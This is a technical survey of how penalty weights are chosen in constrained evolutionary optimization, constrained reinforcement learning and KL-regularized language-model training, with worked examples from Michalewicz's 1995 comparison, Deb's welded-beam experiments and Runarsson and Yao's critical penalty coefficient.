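# Penalty tuning in evolutionary algorithms, constrained reinforcement learning and KL-regularized language-model training

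## Penalties, constraints and the KL term

A penalty function is a term that an optimization method subtracts from an objective it maximizes (or adds to one it minimizes) in proportion to how far a solution breaks the constraints. It turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so a method that can only maximize or minimize a single number can still take the constraints into account. But someone has to choose the penalty weight, which multiplies the penalty and so sets how much improvement in the objective offsets a given violation. The original problem usually provides no guidance on what the weight should be.

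Evolutionary computation, which searches by selecting and varying candidate solutions, relied heavily on penalties in the 1990s. Constrained reinforcement learning uses penalties to train controllers, such as those for simulated robots, that must earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit. Since the late 2010s, developers of language models have used a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point while training it for higher scores.

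All three fields inherited penalties from earlier work. *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* (Coello Coello, 2002) traces penalty functions to Courant in the 1940s, with later extensions by Carroll and by Fiacco and McCormick. Evolutionary methods adopted them from mathematical programming, the study of optimization under constraints, as *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) acknowledges. Lagrange multipliers, which constrained reinforcement learning uses as adjustable penalty weights, are older still. The KL penalty in language-model training has a separate origin, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies as work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). A resemblance between a 1995 genetic algorithm and a current language model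 is therefore weak evidence that one field borrowed from the other, since both could have inherited the same idea.

### Penalized fitness

The evolutionary version starts from an ordinary design problem: minimize f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i. Here x is a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a beam, f(x) is the quantity to minimize, such as the beam's cost, and g_i(x) rises above zero when x breaks constraint i. A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The penalized problem is to minimize

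F(x) = f(x) + r·φ(x), with φ(x) = Σ max(0, g_i(x))²

F(x) is the fitness, r is the penalty weight, and φ (phi) is the sum of the squared violations, which is zero for any feasible x. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) uses this squared form; other researchers give each constraint its own weight. An equality constraint, h(x) = 0, usually becomes |h(x)| − ε ≤ 0, where ε is a small tolerance.

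This is an exterior penalty, which acts only outside the feasible region. An interior penalty grows without limit as x approaches the boundary from inside, so the search has to start at a feasible point. Coello Coello says evolutionary researchers prefer exterior penalties mainly because of this requirement, since finding even one feasible solution is hard in many of their applications.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually random at first, and computes the fitness of each. The better ones become parents, and the algorithm makes new candidates from them by mutation (small random changes) and often by crossover (mixing two parents). Each repetition of this cycle is a generation. In Runarsson and Yao's version, each generation has 200 candidates, and the best 30 become the parents of the next 200. Selection there depends only on rank, so multiplying every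 fitness by ten would leave the same 30 parents. Some evolutionary algorithms instead select in proportion to fitness, so the values themselves also matter. Evolutionary algorithms need no derivatives, and they can get the amount of constraint violation from a simulator instead of a formula.

### A budget on expected cost

Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. What it searches for is a policy, written π: a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A Markov decision process is the standard model of the task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each move. The constrained version adds a cost for each move and a limit on the total:

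maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·R_t] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·C_t]

R_t and C_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and d is the budget. E is the expected value, the average over many runs of the same policy. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight; with γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its undiscounted value. These definitions come from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), but the constrained Markov decision process is older. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) credits it to Kallenberg (1983), Ross (1985) and Altman (1999). When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly, but it doesn't help with a neural network that controls a robot.

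Feasibility is a weaker requirement here than in a beam design, because the constraint limits only the average cost, and single runs can exceed the limit d. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its runs and 2d in the other half has an expected cost of d, so it is feasible. The expected cost also can't be calculated from a formula, so the training software has to estimate it from samples.

The usual way to bring the constraint into the objective is the Lagrangian:

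L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is a penalty weight that training raises when the constraint is violated and lowers when it is slack. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier that minimizes it. If λ is fixed, the term λ·d is constant and doesn't affect the comparison between policies. The problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning with reward R_t − λ·C_t, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this equivalence to apply standard algorithms. Using a hand-picked penalty therefore amounts to optimizing the Lagrangian with λ fixed. Unlike the evolutionary penalty φ, which is zero once a solution is feasible, a fixed λ still rewards lower cost when the policy is well within its budget.

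To improve a policy, most of this work uses policy gradients. A policy gradient method keeps one policy and changes it slightly, many times over. The network has adjustable parameters, written θ, and it picks actions by sampling, so the same state can lead to different actions on different tries. After a batch of runs the software computes, for each action taken, the small change in θ that would have made that action more probable. It multiplies the change by the score that followed and averages over the batch:

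step in θ ∝ E[∇log π(a|s)·(R − λ·C)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in θ that raises its logarithm fastest, and R and C are the reward and cost that followed. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) derive their update this way in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. Most implementations first subtract an average score, so actions with worse results than usual become less probable. As in an evolutionary algorithm, the method does not require differentiating the environment. But the size of the score matters, because a score ten times larger produces a step ten times longer unless the software rescales it.

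### The KL-regularized objective

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one) or, in a coarser description, the whole answer. In training from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a policy gradient method then trains the language model to raise the reward model's score. Without a further constraint, this training can produce text that reads badly despite its high score. The common remedy is to penalize distance from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one from which training starts.

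The measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q it is

KL(p, q) = E[log(p(z)/q(z))], with z drawn from p

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two words with probability 0.5 each, and the trained policy has shifted to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in this example gives about 0.51. If the trained policy uses a word that has probability zero under the reference, the divergence is infinite.

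The objective is then

maximize E[R(q, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

where q is now a prompt, y an answer that the policy π samples, R(q, y) the reward, π_ref the reference policy and β (beta) the KL weight. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which is useful in choosing β. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, apply the penalty answer by answer, by training on R(q, y) − β·log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)). If the policy has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. An answer that has become less probable gains a little. Only the average over the policy's answers has to be zero or more.

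Whether 0.23 points is a lot depends on the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) defines the relative penalty as the raw coefficient divided by the scale of the task reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalize their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers, which at least gives β a stable unit.

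They also give three purposes for the KL term. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy within the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style-writing tasks it is also part of the task, since the human labelers judged style and the KL term was there to encourage coherence. The second purpose deserves some suspicion. The developer wants good answers, and the reward model is a proxy for them that is reliable only near the text it was trained on. The KL divergence is in turn a proxy for how close the policy stays to that text. Unlike a beam that breaks a stress limit, a policy with a high KL divergence may or may not be bad.

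For the same reason, the KL term is only loosely a "constraint". The formula sets no permitted amount of drift and penalizes any departure from the reference model. One can add a limit, as Ziegler and colleagues do in some runs by varying β to reach a target divergence.

With the weight fixed, the objectives look like this:

| | Evolutionary algorithm | Constrained reinforcement learning | KL-regularized training |
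|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | A population of solutions x | One policy π | One policy π |
| Objective | Minimize f(x) + r·φ(x) | Maximize J(π) − λ·J_C(π) | Maximize E[R] − β·KL(π, π_ref) |
| Penalty weight | r | λ | β |
| Penalty is zero when | x satisfies every constraint | Expected cost is zero | π equals π_ref |
| Source of the penalty's value | Usually a direct calculation for each x | An estimate from sampled runs | An estimate from sampled answers |

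### Three difficulties in one variable

A problem small enough to solve by hand already contains most of the trouble. Minimize x subject to x ≥ 1; one can think of x as the thickness of a metal part, where thinner is cheaper and a building code demands at least 1. With a squared penalty, the function to minimize for x below 1 is

F(x) = x + r·(1 − x)²

Its slope is 1 − 2r·(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1 − 1/(2r), so the part is too thin at every finite weight. A weight of r = 1 gives x = 0.5, half the legal thickness, and a weight of 50 gives 0.99.

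Weight sensitivity means that a small change in the penalty weight produces a large change in the kind of solution found. The squared penalty shows it only mildly. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 moves the answer from 0.5 to 0.75, and going from 50 to 51 moves it by about 0.0002. If the penalty is instead the plain shortfall, r·(1 − x), and negative thickness is forbidden, the answer jumps from 0 at r = 0.9 to exactly 1 at r = 1.1, though nothing about 0.9 looks wrong in advance. In mathematical programming, this kind of penalty is called an exact penalty.

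Penalty exploitation occurs when an optimizer violates a constraint because the gain in the objective exceeds the penalty, or because a fault in the software's calculation lets it avoid the penalty. In the squared example, the optimal part saves 1/(2r) in thickness and incurs a penalty of 1/(4r), so the saving is always twice the penalty. Increasing r makes the violation smaller, but some violation always remains worthwhile. A calculation fault is different. If the program rounds x to one decimal place before checking it, a part of thickness 0.96 counts as 1.0 and incurs no penalty, however large r is.

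Schedule dependence means that the result depends on how the penalty weight changes during the search, not only on its final value. For example, a search starts at x = 0 and takes 20 steps, each moving x downhill by 0.001 times the slope of F. With r = 50 throughout, it ends at about 0.87. With r = 1 for the first ten steps and r = 50 for the last ten, it ends at about 0.65, although the final weight is the same.

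More steps would close that gap, because F has a single minimum. On harder problems, more steps may not be enough. Runarsson and Yao argue that a low weight early on drives the population toward the unconstrained optimum, which is harmful if the constrained optimum is far away. If the weight is high from the start and the feasible region is in separate pieces, the population may settle in one piece and be unable to cross to a better one.

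Runarsson and Yao called the choice of r "a difficult optimization problem itself". Twenty-five years later, the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes much the same complaint about reinforcement learning: good penalty coefficients can be hard to find, and a penalty does not guarantee that the policy keeps strictly to the constraint. It is less clear whether a weight that works on one robot or language model works on the next, or whether each needs its own search, as the evolutionary test problems did. When a trained policy breaks a constraint, is the penalty too small, or does its calculation have a gap that no weight would fix? Does a self-adjusting multiplier remove the need for a schedule, or does it introduce a new one with its own settings? *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that report better results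 with β = 0, so it is also unclear when a penalty is worth having at all.

Another question is whether researchers in the later fields read the evolutionary literature or met the same problems independently. Some lessons may not transfer, because an evolutionary algorithm can discard a bad candidate and keep the others, while a policy gradient method has one network, an estimated penalty and, for language models, an objective that is itself a learned estimate.

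## Six penalty methods on five test problems, 1995

By the mid-1990s there were several methods for setting a penalty weight but little basis for choosing among them, because their inventors had tested them on different problems with different algorithms. Michalewicz's 1995 paper *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints* compared six constraint-handling methods on the same five problems, using modified versions of one program, Genocop. He ran each method ten times per problem, with a population of 70 and 5,000 generations per run.

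The problems have between 5 and 13 variables, known optima and very small feasible regions. In a sample of a million random points from each search space, about 0.5% were feasible on test case 3, and between 3 and 111 points were feasible on each of test cases 1, 2 and 5. Test case 4 has three equations, which a random point practically never satisfies.

### The methods

Homaifar, Lai and Qi sort violations by size. For each constraint the user sets boundaries between small and large violations and gives each level its own penalty weight. If v_j(x) is the amount by which x breaks constraint j, the score to minimize is

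f(x) + Σ R_ij·v_j(x)²

where R_ij is the weight for constraint j at violation level i. For every constraint the user has to choose the number of levels, l boundaries and l weights, which makes m(2l + 1) numbers for m constraints. Five constraints with four levels need 45. Michalewicz used four levels with weights of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, a choice he called arbitrary.

Joines and Houck (1994) made the weight grow with the generation number t:

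f(x) + (C·t)^α·Σ v_j(x)^β

This method needs three settings regardless of the number of constraints, and they suggested C = 0.5 and α = β = 2. The low early weight lets the population move through infeasible regions, and the rising weight increases the pressure to leave them. Part of the idea came from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts bad moves less often as a "temperature" falls.

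Michalewicz and Attia, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Constrained Problems* (1994), used a temperature τ to set the penalty weight. Their score is f(x) + (1/(2τ))·Σ v_j(x)², so lowering τ raises the weight. The program runs an evolutionary search until it converges, fills the next population with copies of the best solution, divides τ by ten and searches again. In the standard setting, τ falls from 1 to 0.000001, which raises the weight from 0.5 to 500,000. The penalty omits linear constraints because special mutation and crossover operators keep every candidate within them.

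A worked example minimizes x₁·x₂² subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2. The first stage has no penalty and ends at (−1.5, −1.5), where the sum of squares is 4.5. The sum is about 2.083 at the end of the search with τ = 0.1, and about 2.008 with τ = 0.01. Reducing τ tenfold makes the penalty weight ten times larger and cuts the violation to about a tenth, which is the same 1/(2r) pattern as in the metal part of the previous section.

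Powell and Skolnick (1993) kept a fixed weight r and added a rule that any feasible solution beats any infeasible one. The program enforces the rule by raising the scores of all infeasible candidates until the best of them is no better than the worst feasible one. If the population has no feasible member, selection depends on f(x) + r·Σ v_j(x) alone.

Schoenauer and Xanthakis (1993) handle the constraints one at a time. The population first evolves to reduce violations of the first constraint, until a set share of candidates satisfies it. It then evolves to reduce violations of the second, while the program discards candidates that break the first, and so on. The program considers the objective only after the last constraint. Michalewicz found that the order of the constraints changed the results.

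The last method rejects infeasible candidates. It has no settings, but it works only if the population contains feasible candidates. A random population of 70 contains a feasible point about 30% of the time on test case 3 and less than 1% of the time on the other four. Rejection gave meaningful results only on test case 3, so Michalewicz also ran a version that started from a feasible population. In *The Significance of the Evaluation Function in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Michalewicz raises two further objections to rejection. A search can often reach the optimum more easily by crossing an infeasible region, and when the optimum lies on the boundary of the feasible region, infeasible candidates let the population approach it from more directions. He concedes that rejection may work if the feasible region is convex and takes up a reasonable part of the search space.

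The table gives the median result of the ten runs. A dagger means that the median solution broke at least one constraint by more than 0.001.

| Method | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | −15.000 | 7,049 | 680.6 | 0.054 | 24.3 |
| Violation levels | −15.002† | 2,450† | 681.3† | 0.955 | 29.3† |
| Weight rising with t | −15.000 | 4,213† | 681.1 | 0.812 | 26.9 |
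| One constraint at a time | −15.000 | 8,271 | 681.2 | not run | not meaningful |
| Cooling schedule | −15.000 | 8,206 | 680.7 | 0.064 | 24.4† |
| Powell and Skolnick rule | −15.000 | 2,101† | 682.7 | 0.091 | 22.9† |
| Rejection, feasible start | −14.999 | 8,559 | 681.8 | not run | 27.1 |

The dagger for the Powell and Skolnick rule on test case 5 is in doubt, because Michalewicz lists a violation above 1.0 in his table but calls the solutions feasible in his text.

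On test case 1, the violation-level method scored slightly better than the true optimum, which is possible only because its solution breaks four constraints by small amounts. Michalewicz thought this tendency to end just outside the feasible region was an interesting characteristic of the method, but one would expect it from any squared penalty with a finite weight. On test case 4, by contrast, the violation-level and rising-weight methods satisfied the three equations, but their median objective values were 15 to 18 times the optimum.

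### The infeasible point worth 2,100

Test case 2 has eight variables, and its objective is the sum of the first three. Their lower bounds are 100, 1,000 and 1,000, so no solution, feasible or not, can score below 2,100. The best feasible solution scores 7,049.

Michalewicz gives the coordinates of an infeasible point with an objective value of 2,100. It violates the three linear constraints by about 0.16, 1.12 and 0.30, and satisfies the three nonlinear ones to within rounding. The squared violations sum to about 1.37. Even if the top weight of 1,000 applied to all three, the penalty would be about 1,370 and the total score about 3,470, less than half that of the best feasible solution. Michalewicz called the reward "too large to resist". The violation-level method ended near this point, with a median of 2,450 and three violations between 0.1 and 1.0.

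The third constraint in test case 2, which requires 0.01·(x₈ − x₅) to be at most 1, shows how far off the weights were. If x₈ rises until the constraint is violated by v, and x₅ stays at its optimal value, then x₃ can fall from 5,110 to 5,110/(1 + v). At a weight of 1,000, the penalized objective is lowest when v is about 0.79, which reduces the original objective by about 2,250 and adds a penalty of about 625. To bring this v below 0.001, the weight would have to be about 2.5 million. On test case 1, weights between 100 and 1,000 had been nearly sufficient. Much of the difference comes from units, since the objective in test case 2 runs to thousands while violations of its linear constraints are around 1.

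Two other methods also settled on infeasible points there. The rising-weight method had a median of 4,213, again with three broken constraints. The Powell and Skolnick rule had a median of 2,101, with one violation above 1.0 and two between 0.1 and 1.0, which matches the 2,100 point almost exactly. The highest value in any of the 30 runs of these three methods was 6,056, which is below the feasible optimum, so all 30 runs ended infeasible.

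The Powell and Skolnick result probably reflects a population that never had a feasible member. The method ranks every feasible solution ahead of every infeasible one, but only about one random point in 100,000 is feasible on this problem. When Michalewicz started the method from a feasible population, its results were almost identical to those of rejection with a feasible start. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) explains that the fixed penalty can create an artificial minimum inside the infeasible region, and a population with few feasible members may converge on it. On a two-variable problem with a penalty weight of 1, 11 of Deb's 50 runs with the Powell and Skolnick method never found a feasible solution.

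The methods that ended feasible had medians 16% to 21% above the optimum. The best single run, at 7,378, came from the cooling schedule. That method avoided the trap because its operators enforce the linear constraints directly, so there was no penalty on them for a better objective value to outweigh. Deb later came much closer to the optimum with a genetic algorithm, reaching 7,060 with a rule that ranks infeasible candidates by violation alone.

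### Rising weights and cooling rates

The rising-weight method's failure needs a different explanation, because its final weight was high enough. With the constants that Joines and Houck suggested, the weight is 2,500 at generation 100, 250,000 at generation 1,000 and 6.25 million at generation 5,000. At 6.25 million, the violation of the third constraint that gives the best penalized score is only about 0.0004, yet the median solution broke three constraints by more than 0.1. On the third constraint, a violation of that size is worth keeping only while the weight is below about 21,000, a level it passes at roughly generation 290.

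The population probably settled in the first few hundred generations and then could not follow the minimum as the changing weight moved it. Michalewicz similarly observed that the penalty factor often grew too fast to be useful, that the search had little chance of escaping local optima, and that in most experiments the best individual appeared in early generations.

The nonlinear constraints of test case 2 may explain why the population got stuck. They have a much larger scale than the linear ones, and the 2,100 point lies on their boundaries. Increasing x₄ alone by 1 there violates one of them by 833, which adds a penalty of about 1.7 billion at generation 100. To get back to the feasible region, a candidate has to change several variables at once in nearly the right proportions, and random mutation seldom does this. Michalewicz did not run the problem with a constant weight of 6.25 million,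 so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the schedule and how much from any weight that large.

The same schedule ended with feasible medians on the other four problems. On test case 5, its median of 26.9 was the lowest among the solutions listed as feasible, slightly below that of rejection with a feasible start. Michalewicz noted that the schedule did particularly well on test cases 1 and 5, where the objective is quadratic.

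The cooling schedule did best on test cases 1, 3 and 4 but had trouble with test case 5. Its median score was close to the optimum, but the median solution broke a constraint, and the worst run ended at 44.3. Michalewicz thought the linear constraints were the cause, because keeping every candidate within them seemed to stop the population from moving closer to the optimum. He then divided the temperature by 100 at each stage instead of 10, so the weight reached its final value in four stages instead of seven. He reported a significant improvement but gave no figures.

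Faster cooling helped on one problem in 1995, but a year earlier Michalewicz and Attia had needed slower cooling on another. That problem was to minimize 0.01·x₁² + x₂², with x₁·x₂ and x₁² + x₂² both at least 25. The standard schedule, which divides the temperature by ten at each stage, gave poor results. When they started at τ = 5 and halved the temperature each time, the search was very close to the optimum by the second stage. They left the question of how to control the temperature for a given problem to future research, and the 1995 experiments did not answer it.

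### Ten runs, five problems and the 1996 verdict

Ten runs are enough to show that these penalties can fail badly. A method that fails in all ten has a true success rate below about 26%, with 95% confidence, and on test case 2 the arithmetic of the penalty also explains much of the failure. Ten runs give much weaker support for ranking the methods. On test case 3, the first three medians in the table are within 0.2 of each other, while the worst runs of the same methods range from 682.8 to 689.7, so another ten runs could easily change their order.

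The comparison was also uneven. The cooling method had special operators for linear constraints, while the violation-level method ran with one arbitrary set of weights that a patient user would have tuned. Of the methods in the table, only rejection started from a feasible population. Michalewicz tried such a start with the Powell and Skolnick rule on test case 5 and got the best results of any method on that problem, so some of the differences between methods come from where the search began.

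It is also unclear what the five problems represent. Michalewicz looked for a property that would predict difficulty, such as the number of variables, the number of constraints or the size of the feasible region, and found none. Test cases 1 and 5 each have a quadratic objective and six constraints that hold with no slack at the optimum, yet the methods had quite different difficulties with them. He wrote that having only five test cases made a complete analysis difficult, and he planned to extend the set to 25.

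In 1996 Michalewicz and Schoenauer published a survey with 11 test cases and called the experimental results on many problems "disappointing". According to Deb, they concluded that a plain static penalty, with fixed weights and no refinements, is more robust than the sophisticated methods, because each of those works well on some problems and poorly on others. This conclusion is about consistency across problems, so it doesn't imply that a static penalty comes closest to the optimum on any particular problem. The 1995 comparison could not settle that question because it did not include a plain penalty with one fixed weight per constraint.

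Michalewicz, Deb and colleagues put more weight on the uncertainty in *Test-case Generator for Nonlinear Continuous Parameter Optimization Techniques*. They thought the 1996 results left open how to choose an evolutionary method in advance, and they doubted that a few extra test cases would help. The two accounts are compatible if the static penalty is a default for someone who knows little about the problem.

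They proposed a program that generates test problems with an adjustable number of variables, peaks and feasible regions, and used it to compare constant and rising penalty weights. The test problem had five variables and 100,000 local optima. The objective and the violation were both scaled to roughly 0 to 1, and results were averaged over 250 runs per setting. Constant weights between 0.6 and 0.75 gave the best solutions. Weights below 0.4 gave poor solutions, and quality declined slowly as the weight rose above 1.5. Two rising schedules, one rising linearly to 20 and the other quadratically to 40, always ended with feasible solutions. Both did better than any constant weight above 3 but worse than constant weights between 0.6 and 1.5.

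That result supports a static penalty when the right weight is already known, and a schedule when the guess is likely to be too high. It also depends on the rest of the algorithm. The original runs used tournament selection, which picks two candidates at random and keeps the better one. When Michalewicz and colleagues switched to selection in proportion to fitness and changed nothing else, performance dropped significantly.

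The usual advice at the time, which Michalewicz attributes to Le Riche and colleagues, was the "minimal penalty rule" of keeping the penalty just above the level at which infeasible solutions become optimal. He considered the rule difficult to apply, and the two problems here suggest why. The best weight on the generated problem was below 1, but a squared penalty on test case 2 needs a weight in the millions to make violations negligible.

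## The welded beam and the ranking argument, 1998–2000

In two papers published between 1998 and 2000, researchers tried to do without the penalty weight by changing how an evolutionary algorithm compares candidates. Deb replaced the weight with three rules for choosing between two solutions. Runarsson and Yao kept a trade-off between objective and constraint violation but controlled it with a probability. They also worked out which weights can affect a ranking, and this explains some of the failures of 1995.

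### Fifty runs at each weight

The welded beam is a standard exercise in engineering design. A bar welded to a support has to hold a load of 6,000 pounds at its free end, as cheaply as possible. The four variables are the thickness h and length ℓ of the weld and the depth t and width b of the bar. The cost is

f = 1.10471·h²·ℓ + 0.04811·t·b·(14 + ℓ)

where the first term is for the weld and the second for the bar. There are five constraints. The shear stress in the weld, the bending stress in the bar and the deflection at its end each have an upper limit, the bar must be at least as wide as the weld is thick, and it must not buckle. The best known design costs 2.381, with h and b both about 0.244.

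Deb scaled the constraints so that, for example, a shear stress 10% over its limit counts as a violation of 0.1. He then multiplied the sum of squared violations by a single weight, R. His binary genetic algorithm stored each variable as a string of 10 bits, which allows 1,024 values, and made new candidates by cutting two parents' strings at the same random point and swapping the ends. For each weight, he ran the program 50 times, with a population of 80 and 500 generations per run.

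At R = 1, three runs came within 10% of the best known cost, but 13 runs had found no feasible design after 40,080 evaluations. A weight of 1 is too low for this problem. Making the bar of the best known design 10% narrower lowers the cost by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of about 0.10, mostly for buckling, so the bar that would buckle gets the better score.

With large weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but in most of them the best design cost over 50% more than the best known one. Deb blames premature convergence, in which the population loses its variety before finding a good solution. The large weight did not misplace the optimum, since a larger R brings the minimum of the penalized cost closer to the true optimum. But the first feasible design to appear beats every infeasible one, even if the feasible design is expensive. Deb's selection method gives the best candidate exactly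 two places among the parents, so copies of a lone feasible design can fill a population of 80 in about ten generations if crossover leaves them intact. Crossing two copies of a design only reproduces it, and he lists no mutation for these runs.

A large weight can also create false local optima where several constraints interact. Classical methods deal with this by raising the weight in steps and starting each search from the previous result, as Michalewicz and Attia's cooling schedule did. Deb thought this distortion still affected genetic algorithms, but less so because their operators are random.

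### Three rules in place of a weight

His alternative uses tournament selection. Three rules, which he credits to a personal communication from David Goldberg in 1992, decide which of the two candidates in each tournament is better:

1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible solutions, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. Of two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

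As a formula for the score to minimize, this is

F(x) = f(x) if x is feasible, and f_max + Σ v_j(x) otherwise

where v_j(x) is the scaled violation of constraint j and f_max is the objective value of the worst feasible solution in the current population, or zero if there is none. A penalty weight converts violation into units of the objective so that a program can add the two. Under these rules no comparison uses both quantities, so there is nothing to convert. The program doesn't even need to calculate the cost of an infeasible design, which Deb considers sensible because nobody could build it.

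The rules still weight the constraints against each other. The third rule adds up violations, and the scaling decides how much excess stress is equivalent to a given shortfall in buckling strength. Deb remarks that squaring the violations makes no difference to his method. That is true with one constraint, but with two, a design with violations of 0.5 and 0.5 loses to one with 0.8 and 0 if the program adds them directly, and wins if it squares them first.

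Coello Coello reports that Jiménez and Verdegay proposed nearly the same rules as Deb but compared infeasible solutions by their largest single violation. Powell and Skolnick's 1993 method differed mainly in keeping a weight for comparisons between infeasible solutions. Deb tested it against his own rules on a problem with five variables and 38 constraints, using the same genetic algorithm for both. With a large weight, the older method performed about as well as his rules. With a small weight it got stuck, and in one setting its average result was less than 20% of the best known value. The advantage of his rules on that problem was that they had no weight to tune.

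### What else changed in the beam experiment

When Deb returned to the welded beam with his rules, he also changed the genetic algorithm to a real-coded one, which stored each variable as an ordinary number instead of a string of bits. Its crossover placed two children symmetrically about their parents' midpoint, at a distance that grew with the gap between the parents, so children of similar parents usually stayed close to them. He also added niching, which compared two feasible designs only if they were close together. A feasible design with no close neighbor among those checked won by default. Some runs also used mutation.

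| Coding | Constraint handling | Result of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Fixed weight, R = 1 | 3 within 10% of best known cost, 13 with no feasible design |
| Binary | Fixed weight, large R | All feasible, most over 50% worse |
| Binary | Three rules and niching | None within 50%; best 3.82, median 8.90, worst 14.30 |
| Real-coded | Three rules and niching | 28 within 1% |
| Real-coded | Three rules, niching and mutation, longer runs | All within 0.1% |

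The last row is an impressive result, but the binary rows show that the rules alone don't explain it. With binary coding, the best of the 50 runs was 60% above the best known cost, and without niching, no run came within 50% either. By this measure the rules did worse than a fixed weight of 1, with which three runs came within 10%. In a 1991 study, Deb had reached a cost of 2.43, about 2% above the best, using a binary genetic algorithm and penalty weights, although he found that the results depended heavily on the weights. So binary strings could represent good designs, and a genetic algorithm could find them with suitable weights.

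The comparison lacks a run of a real-coded algorithm with an ordinary fixed weight on the beam, so one can't tell how much of the improvement from over 50% to 0.1% came from the rules. Judging by the pattern in the binary runs, the main difficulty is probably maintaining variety in the population. The rules give the first feasible design the same overwhelming advantage as a large weight does, so something else has to keep the population from collapsing around that design.

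Deb's explanation is similar. He found that the real-coded version kept its feasible candidates more spread out, which gave crossover more varied parents to combine. He also found that when the feasible region is narrow, cutting and swapping bit strings often produces infeasible children from feasible parents.

His results on Michalewicz's test problems also depended on these additions. On test case 5, 41 of 50 runs came within 1% of the optimum, but only after he added mutation, which he says improved performance drastically. On test case 4, which has three equations, niching alone helped little, but 19 of 50 runs came within 1% once he added mutation.

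Coello Coello objected that niching and unusually high mutation rates were apparently necessary to keep the search from stagnating, and that niching adds a parameter that users normally set by trial and error. Deb's niching had two settings, the distance within which designs compete and the number of designs to check. The mutation also followed a schedule. At first it changed one variable on average, by about 1% of its range, and by the end it changed every variable by a smaller amount. However, Deb used the same settings on all the problems and made no effort to tune them, which would have been impossible with a penalty weight.

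The rules became one of the most popular ways to handle constraints, largely because they add no parameters and fit into almost any evolutionary algorithm. But Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello describe many later projects in which the rules led to premature convergence. The remedies included extra mutation operators, separate subpopulations and the regular replacement of the worst candidates with random ones. Many of these remedies had their own parameters.

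### The critical penalty coefficient

Runarsson and Yao asked what a penalty weight does when selection depends only on rank. Take two candidates, a and b, with objective values f_a and f_b and total violations φ_a and φ_b. Their penalized scores are equal when f_a + r·φ_a = f_b + r·φ_b, which gives

r* = (f_b − f_a)/(φ_a − φ_b)

The critical penalty coefficient r* of a pair of candidates is the penalty weight at which they rank equally. Suppose a is feasible with a cost of 10, and b has a cost of 4 and a violation of 2. Then r* = (4 − 10)/(0 − 2) = 3, so b ranks first when the weight is below 3 and a ranks first when it is above 3. If one candidate is better on both cost and violation, r* is negative and no penalty weight can change their order.

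A third candidate, c, with a cost of 6 and a violation of 1, makes the effect on a whole population visible:

| Weight r | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | b, c, a |
| 2 to 3 | c, b, a |
| 3 to 4 | c, a, b |
| Above 4 | a, c, b |

With a weight below 2, the ranking is the same as sorting by objective alone, which Runarsson and Yao call under-penalization. With a weight above 4, it is the same as sorting by violation alone, which they call over-penalization. For any population, the lower limit is the smallest critical coefficient between neighbors when the candidates are sorted by objective, and the upper limit is the largest when they are sorted by violation. The ranking depends on both objective and violation only when the weight is between these limits.

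A change in r matters only if it reorders the candidates. In the example, raising r from 2.1 to 2.9 changes nothing, but raising it from 2.9 to 3.1 swaps two candidates. When r is above the upper limit, feasible candidates come first, ordered by objective value, and infeasible ones follow, ordered by violation. Deb's rules produce the same order, apart from differences in how violations are added up. Zhou and He later showed in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* that, with a properly chosen coefficient, comparing penalized scores is equivalent to preferring feasible points or to preferring better objective values. Deb's method therefore avoids the search for a weight by always over-penalizing, so the early convergence of his binary runs is to be expected.

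### Why the interval moves

The limits come from the current population, so they can change in every generation. The metal part from the first section, which has a legal minimum thickness of 1, shows how much they can change. Compared with a part of thickness 1, a thinner part of thickness x saves 1 − x and has a squared violation of (1 − x)², so the critical coefficient is 1/(1 − x). It is 2 for a thickness of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. A weight of 50 is more than enough to reject the first two parts, but the third still ranks above a legal part. The critical coefficient rises as the population approaches the boundary of the feasible region, so a fixed weight that was too high can become too low.

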